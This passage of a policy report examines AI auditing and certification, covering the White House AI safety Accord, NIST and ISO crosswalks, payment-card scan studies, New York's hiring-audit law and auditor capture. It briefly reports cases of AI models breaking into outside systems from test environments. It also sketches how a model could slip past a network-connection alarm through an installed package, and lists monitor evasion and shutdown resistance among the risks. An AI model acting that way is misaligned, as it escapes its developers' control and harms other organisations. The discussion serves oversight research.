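4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

Recent incidents prompted the wording on hacking. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models running in test environments got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

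"Operating as intended" leaves a large gap, because the company decides what it intends. A developer's only control against such break-ins might be an alarm that sounds when a model under test opens a web connection. An auditor could confirm that the alarm works every time and give a favourable report, even though the model could also get out through a software package it had installed. SAS 70 audits had the same weakness, because companies chose their own objectives.

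In early December the White House and the companies agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the promise to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026". The companies also committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on 31 December.

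The companies will write the minimum standards themselves. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that they are to set the standards for internal controls by the end of January, and Mascellino reports that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The companies will communicate with the White House task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, so it would be a convenient place to draft a common text, though "internal standards" could also mean that each of the six companies writes its own.

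The government may later form its own views. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force has commissioned a study from the president's science and technology advisers that covers "model control and accountability". The task force has 120 days from mid-October, until about 12 February, which is nearly two weeks after the companies' standards are due. Whoever drafts first usually has an advantage, because reviewers find it easier to suggest changes to an existing list than to start another one.

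Nobody can enforce the Accord directly. It creates no regulatory duties, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. It may still have some indirect legal effect. American law forbids businesses to deceive their customers, so a company that falsely claimed to have met the Accord could face legal action for that claim. Mascellino notes that the text allows for the measures to become law eventually. Legislators would then probably start from the standards the six companies had been using.

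No certificate on the market would satisfy the whole Accord, because the first layer covers what models can do during training, which neither AIUC-1 nor ISO/IEC 42001 tests. A developer might offer an ISO/IEC 42001 audit as part of the third layer, since the Accord doesn't specify a method, but the audit would be weak evidence of whether its models can break out of a test environment.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets a higher standard, recommending that audits examine the whole organisation, including its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. It also proposes AI Assurance Levels to standardise what different audits can conclude. The first level would be a baseline for all frontier AI, and the second a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The Accord has no comparable levels, so "independently audited" could describe a week of interviews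 at one company and months of testing with full access to the models at another.

The Accord is separate from the framework the White House uses to vet frontier models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in August, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that the administration has no plans to publish the vetting framework. Buyers should be suspicious of any vendor that advertises a mapping to it, because they could not check any of the mapping's rows.

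### The audit firms' objections

The best-known criticism of the Accord comes from prospective auditors. Desai (2026), the head of Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* that the agreement calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and writes a favourable report on controls it helped design. The four layers do not clearly rule this out.

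She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships, and outside review of assessors' quality, with accreditation "where appropriate". In her article, she also praises the joint offering of the AICPA and AIUC as a promising step.

Schellman has a commercial interest here. It sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and it is an AIUC-1 auditor. If the companies adopted Desai's proposals, Schellman would qualify easily, while a small research group that is excellent at breaking models but has no accreditation might not. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have skills the other lacks. Her criticism of the Accord is correct regardless of who benefits, because the text defines neither "independent" nor "auditor". Her remedies need more scrutiny, because their details would decide who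 gets the work.

Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, published a similar appeal three days later. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) openly argues that a credible audit market protects the public and also keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both motives can be genuine, and A-LIGN already competes with cheap, fast firms for SOC 2 work.

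### Contracts and public procurement

A customer can make any private list binding by naming it in a contract. Most business contracts are confidential, but some public bodies publish their terms. The supplier policy of Alabama's school-employee health plan, for instance, covers SOC 2 and HITRUST, neither of which was designed for AI. When a clause names a certificate, the vendor satisfies it by producing the certificate, and nobody needs to check the mapping behind it. A bad mapping therefore does the most damage under such a clause, because the buyer has already agreed to accept the certificate.

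The wording of the clause determines what the supplier must certify. If a retailer's contract requires its supplier to "hold a current AIUC-1 certificate", the supplier could comply by certifying a different agent from the one it sells the retailer. A better clause would name the agent, the version of the standard and the tests to repeat after a change, and would entitle the retailer to the quarterly results.

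US federal purchasing terms for AI rely more on documents than on certificates. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies that buy large language models to obtain items such as the vendor's acceptable-use policy, technical documentation on the model, and a way for users to report bad outputs. A vendor certified to ISO/IEC 42001 probably has most of this on file, but the certificate doesn't replace the documents.

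Public buyers in the EU can't normally insist on one certificate. Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, an authority that asks for a quality-assurance certificate must recognise equivalent ones from other member states. It must also accept other proof of equivalent measures from a bidder that couldn't get the certificate in time through no fault of its own. A city that asked every bidder for ISO/IEC 42001 certification would therefore have to consider such proof from a small company. This makes it harder for a private certificate to become compulsory through public purchasing, though a busy official may still find the familiar certificate easier to score. A good crosswalk could help the smaller bidder by showing point by point why its system is equivalent.

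### Insurance terms

An insurer can make a control a condition of cover by asking about it on the application form. In 2022 Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, but Travelers alleged that this protected only its firewall and not its servers. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A compliance platform could lead a company into the same mistake if it marks a control as passed after testing fewer systems than the insurer's question covers.

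AI certificates don't yet have this kind of effect on ordinary insurance. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An insurer that adds the broadest exclusion doesn't pay for injury or damage arising from generative AI, even if the policyholder has a certificate. Insurance that depends on a certificate, such as the cover AIUC arranges for agents that pass its standard, is still a specialist product.

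### Force in effect and force only expected

The table sorts these sources by whether they already bind anyone in December 2026.

| Source | Status | Would a crosswalk or certificate satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas safe harbour | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Not alone; a certificate is some evidence, if the company found the violation itself |
| California's SB 53 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | It requires none, but a developer must keep the promises it publishes |
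| Contracts that name SOC 2 or HITRUST | In effect | Yes, if the certificate matches the clause |
| Answers on insurance applications | In effect | Only if the certificate covers what the insurer asked about |
| White House Accord | Voluntary; dates of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Unclear until the companies write their standards |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Expected on 1 January 2027 | No |
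| EU high-risk duties | Expected on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Only through a standard cited in the Official Journal |
| OpenAI's federal blueprint | A proposal | Depends on what Congress enacts |

Of the sources listed, only contracts can make a certificate sufficient by itself, and the certificates they name are mostly older ones for security. A vendor that tells customers they legally need an AI certificate today is therefore almost always exaggerating.

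Although it is voluntary, the Accord could change this sooner than the EU's standards. Six of the most important AI companies are due to have minimum standards by the end of January, and their auditors will need something to test against. If the companies publish those standards, compliance platforms will probably map them to their own controls within days, and business customers may start asking smaller AI vendors to meet them too.

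## Checking for dilution: what is lost between the rule and the certificate

A buyer who writes a certificate into a contract has agreed to accept it, so the time to look for missing content is before signing. Few buyers can read a whole crosswalk. It is quicker to pick one requirement that matters to the purchase and follow it as far as the audit report:

1. Copy the requirement from the current official text.
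2. Write down its object (the thing it applies to), the required outcome, the threshold, the timing and the people it protects. If the text leaves one out, write "none".
3. Read the control that the vendor maps to the requirement, and mark which of the five parts it still contains.
4. Do the same for the test, including the evidence the auditor accepts.
5. Do the same for the report or certificate.

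Writing "none" where the law sets no threshold shows that the vendor didn't drop one. A regulator could trace one requirement through ten vendors' controls in the same way and see whether they all drop the same part.

### Tracing NIST's Measure 2.6

Under Measure 2.6 of NIST's AI framework, an organisation should regularly evaluate its AI system for the safety risks it has identified. It should show that the system it plans to deploy is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's risk tolerance, and that the system "can fail safely", particularly when operating beyond the limits of its knowledge. The organisation's safety metrics should reflect reliability, real-time monitoring and response times when the system fails.

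Suppose a company sells hospitals a chatbot that answers nurses' questions about drug doses. If a nurse asks about a drug that is missing from the chatbot's reference data, failing safely means declining to answer and telling the nurse to call a pharmacist. A tester could ask 300 independent questions about such drugs and count the invented doses. If there were none, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%.

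The ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk on NIST's site matches Measure 2.6 to four ISO items: event logs, operation and monitoring, verification and validation, and risk assessment. This is a much better match than the one for Measure 2.7, since all four items relate to safety, but none of their titles mentions safe failure. The row also omits the ISO items on assessing impacts on individuals and society, so the patients who would receive the wrong dose are left out at the first step. The same table does list those items for Measure 2.11, on fairness.

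Vendors handle the next step in different ways. The compliance tool myctrl.tools, in *MEASURE-2.6*, lists NIST's text almost word for word as a control. That loses nothing, but it leaves every decision about testing to someone else. Drata's DCF-807, "Risk Tolerance", is more specific but corresponds to only one clause of Measure 2.6. A company can support it with a leadership statement or meeting minutes.

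| Part | Measure 2.6 | Matched ISO items | DCF-807 and its evidence | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The AI system | The AI system | The company's attitude to risk | The company's management system |
| Outcome | The system is safe and fails safely | Validation, monitoring, logs and a risk assessment | A statement or minutes on file | The management system meets the standard |
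| Threshold | Remaining risk within the company's tolerance | Left to the company | Left to the company; minutes may contain none | None shown |
| Timing | Before deployment, then regularly | Validation, then monitoring in use | When leaders approve the statement | Surveillance audit every year |
| People protected | Those the company identified as at risk, such as patients | Impact items left out | None | None |

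The chatbot company may still have tested safe failure thoroughly, because a careful company would include unfamiliar drugs in its validation. But the certificate doesn't show the results, so the hospital should ask for them. *Working Checklists for the NIST AI RMF*, by Airia, another AI software vendor, calls a bias test "theater" if a company runs it once on a demonstration dataset. A real test uses production data, recurs on a schedule and leaves a record that includes the bad results. The same distinction applies to tests of safe failure.

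Even a threshold that reaches the certificate unchanged can be misleading. NIST warns that risk measurements can be "oversimplified, gamed, lack critical nuance". For example, the company could choose 300 drugs with names so odd that any chatbot would decline to answer.

### What passing a payment-card scan proves

The best measurements of what a passing result proves come from payment-card security. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with 35 security flaws and tried to get it certified, ordering scans from six companies, four of them on the card industry's approved list. The scanners worked over the internet and could in principle have detected 29 of the flaws. After each scan, the researchers repaired only what the scanner required and repeated the scan until the shop passed.

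All six scanners certified a shop that still had serious flaws. The best one detected 21 of the 29 flaws and left seven in place. The weakest detected seven, and the shop it certified still had about 25. None of the six detected that the shop accepted customers' login details over an unencrypted connection.

All six scanners also reported that the shop's database was open to the internet. Under the industry's scanning guide, that should mean a failure, but only two failed the shop for it. In the five-part procedure, this is a threshold that the rule contains but four of the reports did not apply.

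The other six flaws could not be seen from outside. One was storing the card's security code, which Minnesota's law forbids. Most online merchants are too small to need an on-site audit, so they report on such matters themselves in a questionnaire. A scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the questionnaire's longest version.

Rahaman and colleagues then ran 17 light tests of their own on 1,203 live websites that take cards. On 1,031 of them (86%), they found at least one violation that should have prevented certification. They assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan, because banks require one, but they didn't confirm it. The most common of these violations, found on 63% of sites, was loading outside scripts without checking them for tampering. The researchers rated it medium severity. Far fewer sites (14%) sent sensitive information without forcing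 an encrypted connection.

So the 86% figure is good evidence that many shops fell short of the standard, but weaker evidence of how dangerous they were. The scanner experiment covered only six scanners, two of which shared the same scanning system, and the paper is inconsistent about whether five or all six broke the scanning guidelines. Still, all six, including one that charged $2,995 a year, certified the faulty shop.

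### Flaws that remain after perfect compliance

A company can also follow a standard exactly and remain insecure because the standard is flawed. In *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020), six researchers read three American security standards line by line, assuming that an organisation did only what each one required. They recorded 148 concerns. Four outside experts who worked with the standards professionally then checked 49 of these concerns.

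| Standard | Controls | Concerns | Checked | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax agency's rules on taxpayer data | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| PCI DSS | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Power industry's system security standard | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

The tax rules required people to change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write them down near their desks. The power standard required companies to keep logs for 90 days, although skilled intruders can go unnoticed for years. PCI DSS had two extra checks that applied only to organisations already using wireless scanning or automated monitoring, so an organisation worried about fines could avoid failing them by using neither.

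Experts confirmed 36 of the 49 concerns they reviewed, but this 73% rate can't be applied to all 148 concerns because the researchers deliberately gave the experts the most serious ones first. PCI DSS and the power standard each had only one reviewer, and another person might have answered differently. The power expert confirmed only one concern outright and pointed out that other standards in the same series cover some of the gaps.

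All four experts had seen auditors use these documents as line-by-line checklists, so the assumption of literal compliance is plausible. As the study illustrates, all five parts in the five-part procedure can carry over into the certificate and still describe the wrong precaution.

### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144 has been in force since July 2023, long enough for researchers to study what a legally required AI audit achieves. The law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit and notify applicants. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people in each sex and race group, or how often it scores them above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio.

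In the law's first months, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search 391 employers' websites as job seekers would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. A missing audit might mean that the employer broke the law or that it had nothing to audit, an ambiguity the paper calls "null compliance". The researchers couldn't tell which was true, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two employers can use identical software and only one of them needs an audit.

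Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work* and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data, because vendors often hold it and the law puts duties only on employers. Not every auditor with a published audit agreed to take part, so the interviews may leave out some who had better experiences.

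*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the most complete study of the audits themselves, found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below the 0.80 benchmark. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with such a result can keep using the tool under that law, though other discrimination laws still apply. The earlier reports that Wright and colleagues collected looked better, with 96% of ratios above 0.80, but that figure counts individual ratios. One report can contain dozens, so it can easily include at least one below 0.80.

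The city's rules also let auditors pool results from several employers that use the same tool, so an audit may contain no data from the company that publishes it. Auditors can use test data if real data are too scarce, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used randomly generated applicant scores, which provide no information about the tool.

Missing information is more common. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.90, and 30 other applicants didn't state their sex. If all 30 were women, the true ratio would be 0.69 if the tool rejected them all (45/130 divided by 0.5) and 1.15 if it advanced them all. The true ratio is probably somewhere in between, but readers can't see that uncertainty in a published ratio of 0.90.

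Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for the audit, but their paper *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) describes problems with the audit's data requirements, the groups it covers and its metrics. They would, however, benefit from a law that required more testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) says that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

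It helps to separate these failures, because better audit criteria would fix only some of them.

| Failure | Where it comes from | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Employers can decide that their tool is exempt | Scope of the law | Define tools by what they do |
| Vendors hold data but have no duties | Scope of the law | Require vendors to supply it |
| Audits needn't cover age or disability | Scope of the law | Add those groups |
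| An employer may keep using a tool with a low ratio | The law has no threshold | Set one, or require an investigation |
| Auditors pool data from other employers | Audit criteria | Report each employer's own results |
| Auditors use random scores | Audit criteria | Set minimum standards for test data |
| Ratios leave out applicants of unknown race or sex | Audit criteria | Publish the possible range |

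Only the last three rows show dilution in the strict sense. In the others, the missing content was never in the law, so even a conscientious auditor couldn't have restored it.

Enforcement was also weak. New York's State Comptroller examined the city agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In a December 2025 audit, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency found one potential violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

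The agency had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but reading websites more carefully won't solve this null-compliance problem, because inspectors still can't see a tool that an employer has privately decided is exempt. The city has also passed *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (New York City Council, 2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

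### Where lists help

Checklists do seem to work for flaws that every auditor tests for and refuses to pass. The two halves of the payment-card study allow a rough comparison of what the six scanners required with what the researchers later found on live sites.

| Flaw | Scanners that required a repair | Live sites with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Default database password | 6 | 0% |
| File directories open to visitors | 6 | 0% |
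| An unsafe debugging feature left on | 6 | 4% |
| Missing security headers | 4 | 23% |
| Database open to the internet | 2 | 5% |
| Encryption certificate for the wrong domain | 1 | 3% |
| Outside scripts not checked for tampering | 1 | 63% |
| Sensitive information without forced encryption | 0 | 14% |

The three flaws that all the scanners rejected were rare or absent. The pattern has exceptions, since certificates for the wrong domain were also rare even though only one scanner required shops to fix them. Most shops would also presumably set a database password without any scanner's help. Still, the comparison fits the common-sense view that companies fix whatever would make them fail.

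A short, checkable list is most valuable to small companies. The shop's owner may never have heard of an open file directory, and one approved scanner in the study would point it out for $250 a year. Large organisations can treat a list as a minimum. New York City's cyber-defence agency, which provided two of the experts for Stevens and colleagues, already had protections that went beyond the tax rules and removed some of the researchers' concerns. A company with no security staff is unlikely to add protections beyond the list.

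Certifiers such as HITRUST also point to low breach rates among their certificate holders, but those rates could be low just because more careful companies seek certificates. Suppose 500 careful companies each have a 1% chance of a breach in a year, 500 careless ones each have a 5% chance, and certification changes neither figure. If 400 careful companies and 100 careless ones get certified, the certified group will average nine breaches a year and the uncertified group 21, so the certifier could truthfully advertise that its customers have less than half as many breaches.

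The figures may also leave out some breaches, because customers may not report every one and a certifier may count only those in the part of the business it examined. Auditors certified the retailer Target under PCI DSS in September 2013, two months before thieves stole data on 40 million cards, but one case can't show whether certified retailers have fewer breaches on average.

A fairer comparison would use a rule that subjects similar companies to different requirements. The card networks generally require an on-site audit once a merchant exceeds six million transactions a year. Researchers could compare breaches at merchants just above and just below that line, which should otherwise be similar. Breaches are rare, so the researchers would need records of many merchants over several years, and the networks and banks hold most of those records. AI certificates are too new for such a study.

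### Frontier risks

The five-part procedure gives a discouraging result for the gravest AI risks, including dangerous capabilities such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The model itself should be tested for these, both with and without its safeguards, since a thief or a determined user might get around them. No current certificate covers such testing. AIUC-1 comes closest, but it covers only an agent as a business has set it up.

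The other main risk is loss of human control, for example if a model evades monitoring, resists shutdown or leaves the environment its developer put it in. AIUC-1's tests for unauthorised tool calls cover a small part of this. But the four break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic reported happened in test environments, so even a perfect audit of a customer's agent wouldn't have covered them.

Certification can also come too late, because a model can acquire a dangerous ability during training, months before there is a product to certify. NIST's Generative AI Profile lists help with making weapons among its risks, so a crosswalk can easily include a row for it. A reader who sees a control in that row should ask who tested the model, at what stage, and with which safeguards switched off.

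### Repairs to mappings and tests

The easiest fix would be for publishers to add a column to their crosswalks listing what each control leaves out. For Measure 2.6, the entry might be "doesn't test safe failure; threshold chosen by the company; no assessment of harm to patients". Someone who has already done the mapping properly can write that in a few minutes. Vendors have little reason to volunteer it while their competitors show a tick with no gaps listed, so buyers or regulators would probably have to require it.

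A public register of mappings would let outsiders check them. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for New York's audits, and found that some companies had posted a new audit over an old one at the same web address. They recommend collecting audits in a central, public place, in a standard format, and keeping earlier versions. A register of mappings should do the same, and also record the version of each text, the reason for each match and any corrections. In New York, it would also need a declaration from employers that claim to have no tool covered by the law. Otherwise an empty entry would be as hard to interpret as a missing web page is now.

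Someone must also be responsible for receiving corrections. Stevens and colleagues found no clear process for reporting flaws in the standards they studied. They contacted the tax agency nine times over three months and got only automated replies. The card industry's council was more responsive and changed its draft of the next version to cover an organisation's whole network, not just the part holding card data.

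Expiry dates would eventually remove mappings based on outdated text, such as the Secure Controls Framework's row for the old Article 4. But a law can change the week after someone renews a mapping, so a mapping should also lapse when either of the texts it links changes. A test result should lapse when the vendor changes the model or its tools.

The payment-card experiment suggests a way to improve the tests themselves that AI certifiers haven't widely adopted. A regulator or accreditation body could build an AI agent with known flaws, submit it to several auditors as an ordinary client, and publish how many flaws each one missed. The card industry already uses faulty test sites to approve scanners, and it keeps changing the sites so that scanners can't be tuned to pass them. All four approved scanners in the study had passed such a test and still certified the researchers' flawed shop,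 so auditors would need to be checked often and with realistic flaws.

Public bodies could also write more of the controls. In August 2025, NIST proposed a set of AI control overlays, which would adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses, such as running AI agents. In December 2025, it published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. A vendor claiming to follow either should give the version and date, because a mapping to an early draft may not match later versions. Both deal with security, so they could make Measure 2.7 much easier to test but would do little to help test for safe failure.

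That detail could instead come from NIST's Playbook, which suggests actions for each part of the AI framework. According to a notice on NIST's *Manage* page, the Playbook will be updated after the framework. Arbour (2026), in *CLS Labs Contributes to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, reports that a security vendor has already sent NIST suggested actions for Measure 2.6, based on more than 1.5 million adversarial probes of AI models. Such probes are useful for finding out what an attacker can do, but a nurse's question about an unfamiliar drug is ordinary use. A hospital that wants to know how the chatbot handles that question could have its own pharmacist write the test, probably in an afternoon.

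## Checking for capture: who controls the criteria and who pays the auditor

Most people who write and apply AI criteria earn money from certificates, unlike a hospital pharmacist who writes a test for a drug chatbot and gains nothing by making it easy. That income can distort a certificate in three ways, each of which leaves a sign that an outsider can look for.

| Route to capture | How it works | Sign to look for |
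|---|---|---|
| Sellers shape the criteria | Companies that sell AI products, or tools for passing the audit, help write the requirements | A requirement becomes easier, or fits a contributor's product better, without any new evidence about the risk |
| Auditors depend on those they judge | An auditor needs a client or platform for its next job | Results bunch just inside the pass mark, or the biggest clients get the most lenient audits |
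| Officials defer to common practice | Regulators and judges come to treat what most companies do as what the law means | An official accepts a policy or certificate as proof without asking whether it worked |

All three can happen without bribery or dishonesty. For example, an engineer who has built a good safeguard will sincerely believe that everyone should have a similar one.

### An experiment with paid auditors in Gujarat

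The best evidence on what happens when companies pay their own auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required many of its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The safeguards looked strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

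But the plant chose and paid the auditor, and hardly anyone checked the readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

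In 2009 the researchers and the regulator randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a different system, which lasted two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
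- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. At those plants, 29% of audits had reported a reading within the legal limit when the true level was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low that they looked suspicious. Under the new system, false reports of compliance were 80% less common.

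Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants they had been randomly assigned to. So the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audit visits, the plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations.

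The experiment doesn't show which of the four changes had the largest effect, because the researchers introduced them together. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. The new system also did nothing about plants that ignored the audit requirement. About 30% of plants in each group submitted no report in the first year, and some claimed that the rule didn't apply to them, much as employers in New York do with hiring audits.

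### How much of this applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in other industries. An AI vendor chooses and pays its auditor, just as the factories did, so the auditor has a similar incentive to favor the client. The strength of that incentive in AI audits is unknown because nobody has published a comparable set of repeated AI audits.

Repeat checks would work well for performance tests. A second team could take 200 of the 1,000 attacks an auditor claims to have run on a refund agent, run them again, and compare the results. The vendor would have to keep the audited version available, and the team would have to allow for chance, because the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. Pollution readings also vary, and the researchers handled that by averaging many of them.

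Audits of human oversight or governance are harder to repeat than chimney sampling, where two engineers should get about the same number. Two auditors who read the same oversight policy could honestly disagree about whether it is adequate, and an accuracy bonus would then reward an auditor for guessing what the second auditor will think.

The largest difference is that the law required Gujarat's plants to be audited. A plant that disliked its assigned auditor couldn't switch to another certificate, whereas an AI vendor could drop AIUC-1 and advertise ISO/IEC 42001 instead. Random assignment would therefore need a legal requirement, or large customers who refuse to accept any other certificate. The drop in pollution also depended on a regulator that punished bad results. An honest audit for a voluntary certificate has less effect if its only readers are the vendor and a few customers who have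 already signed.

However, buyers can use one of the study's clues now by comparing the price of an audit with the cost of doing it. If an auditor charges $6,000 for manual attacks that should take 60 hours, and a competent tester costs $150 an hour, the work alone would cost $9,000. Automation might explain the low price, but the buyer should ask which tests a person ran.

### The comparison with credit ratings

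Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and this arrangement contributed to inflated ratings on debt that later went bad. An issuer that expected a poor rating from one agency could go to another.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that give more specific evidence. One found that, within a single rating agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the team closer to the business. The other compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This second method would suit AI certificates. Large buyers often run their own test attacks on a vendor's agent before they deploy it, so a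 researcher could check whether certified agents from an auditor's biggest clients do worse in those tests than certified agents from its other clients.

AI certificates have some advantages over bond ratings. Bond issuers could shop among several agencies, but only AIUC can issue an AIUC-1 certificate, so a lenient audit firm can't sell its own version. AIUC's tests also involve attacks that a sceptical customer can repeat. However, everyone can see when a bond defaults. If an AI agent gives bad advice to a thousand people, most of them may never find out, so a lenient AI certifier could keep its reputation longer than a lenient rating agency.

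### How common practice becomes the law

The late sociologist and legal scholar Lauren Edelman spent decades studying how employers' own procedures changed the meaning of American civil rights law. She called the process legal endogeneity, because the meaning of the law comes partly from inside the organisations it is supposed to govern. It has six steps:

1. Legislators pass a broad rule. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers unsure how to show they were complying.
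2. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend visible measures, such as grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies.
3. Employers adopt the measures to reduce their legal risk and to show good faith. Soon an employer without them looks careless.
4. Managers run the procedures according to their own priorities. A complaint of racial bias may end up in the files as a personality clash.
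5. Employees and lawyers start to argue about the procedures, such as whether a worker filed the internal complaint correctly.
6. Judges, who see the same procedures in case after case, begin to treat their existence as evidence that the employer didn't discriminate.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule*, tested the last step on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished opinions that only mentioned a procedure, those that treated it as relevant, and those that deferred to it, meaning that the judge inferred fair treatment from the procedure without examining whether it was any good. Deference became more common over time. Judges were most likely to defer when the employee had little power, and when the legal claim required them to judge conduct they couldn't observe directly.

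This is strong evidence that judges' reasoning changed, but weaker evidence that they decided cases wrongly. Some grievance procedures do protect workers, and a judge who trusts a good one may reach the right result. Most disputes settle without a written opinion. A later article by Krieger, Best and Edelman uses the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The Supreme Court's 1998 decision in Faragher v. City of Boca Raton shows the difference between using a procedure as evidence and deferring to it. The Court gave employers a defence to some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the worker had unreasonably failed to use the employer's safeguards. That made a complaints policy very valuable to employers. But Boca Raton lost, because the Court looked at whether the city's policy had reached the people it was supposed to protect,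 and the city had never distributed it to its beach lifeguards.

AI law already has the early conditions for this: broad duties, consultants who recommend standard measures, and vendors who adopt them. Suppose a rejected applicant sues an employer over its hiring software, and the employer produces an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a policy on human oversight. A deferential judge would conclude from these documents that the employer had been careful. A judge following the approach in Faragher would ask how often the reviewers overruled the software and whether they had time to read the applications. That judge might still find for the employer, but would have much better evidence for doing so.

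Lawmakers can defer to a private assessment without being captured. When Washington State's legislators protected retailers that had passed a recent payment-card assessment, they did so in public, where voters could object. The process Edelman describes is harder to notice because it happens gradually and nobody votes on it. AI certificates are too new for a study of court opinions like hers, but researchers could start recording now how regulators and judges use the certificates and whether they examine the audits behind them.

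### The dispute over AIUC

AIUC draws more criticism on this subject than other certifiers do because it combines so many roles, from writing the standard to arranging the insurance. According to Zeltser, the security researcher Zack Korman has argued that combining these roles creates conflicts of interest at every step.

Conflicts of interest could arise in setting the standard, testing against it and auditing. A standard that most applicants fail would lead to few certificate sales. A tester who wants the client to renew next year has a reason to accept a weak repair. An auditor that offends AIUC could lose its right to audit. Schellman, AIUC's first accredited auditor, insists that no conflicts of interest affect its conclusions. It may well do careful work, but it needs AIUC's permission to audit, and its clients can choose another firm.

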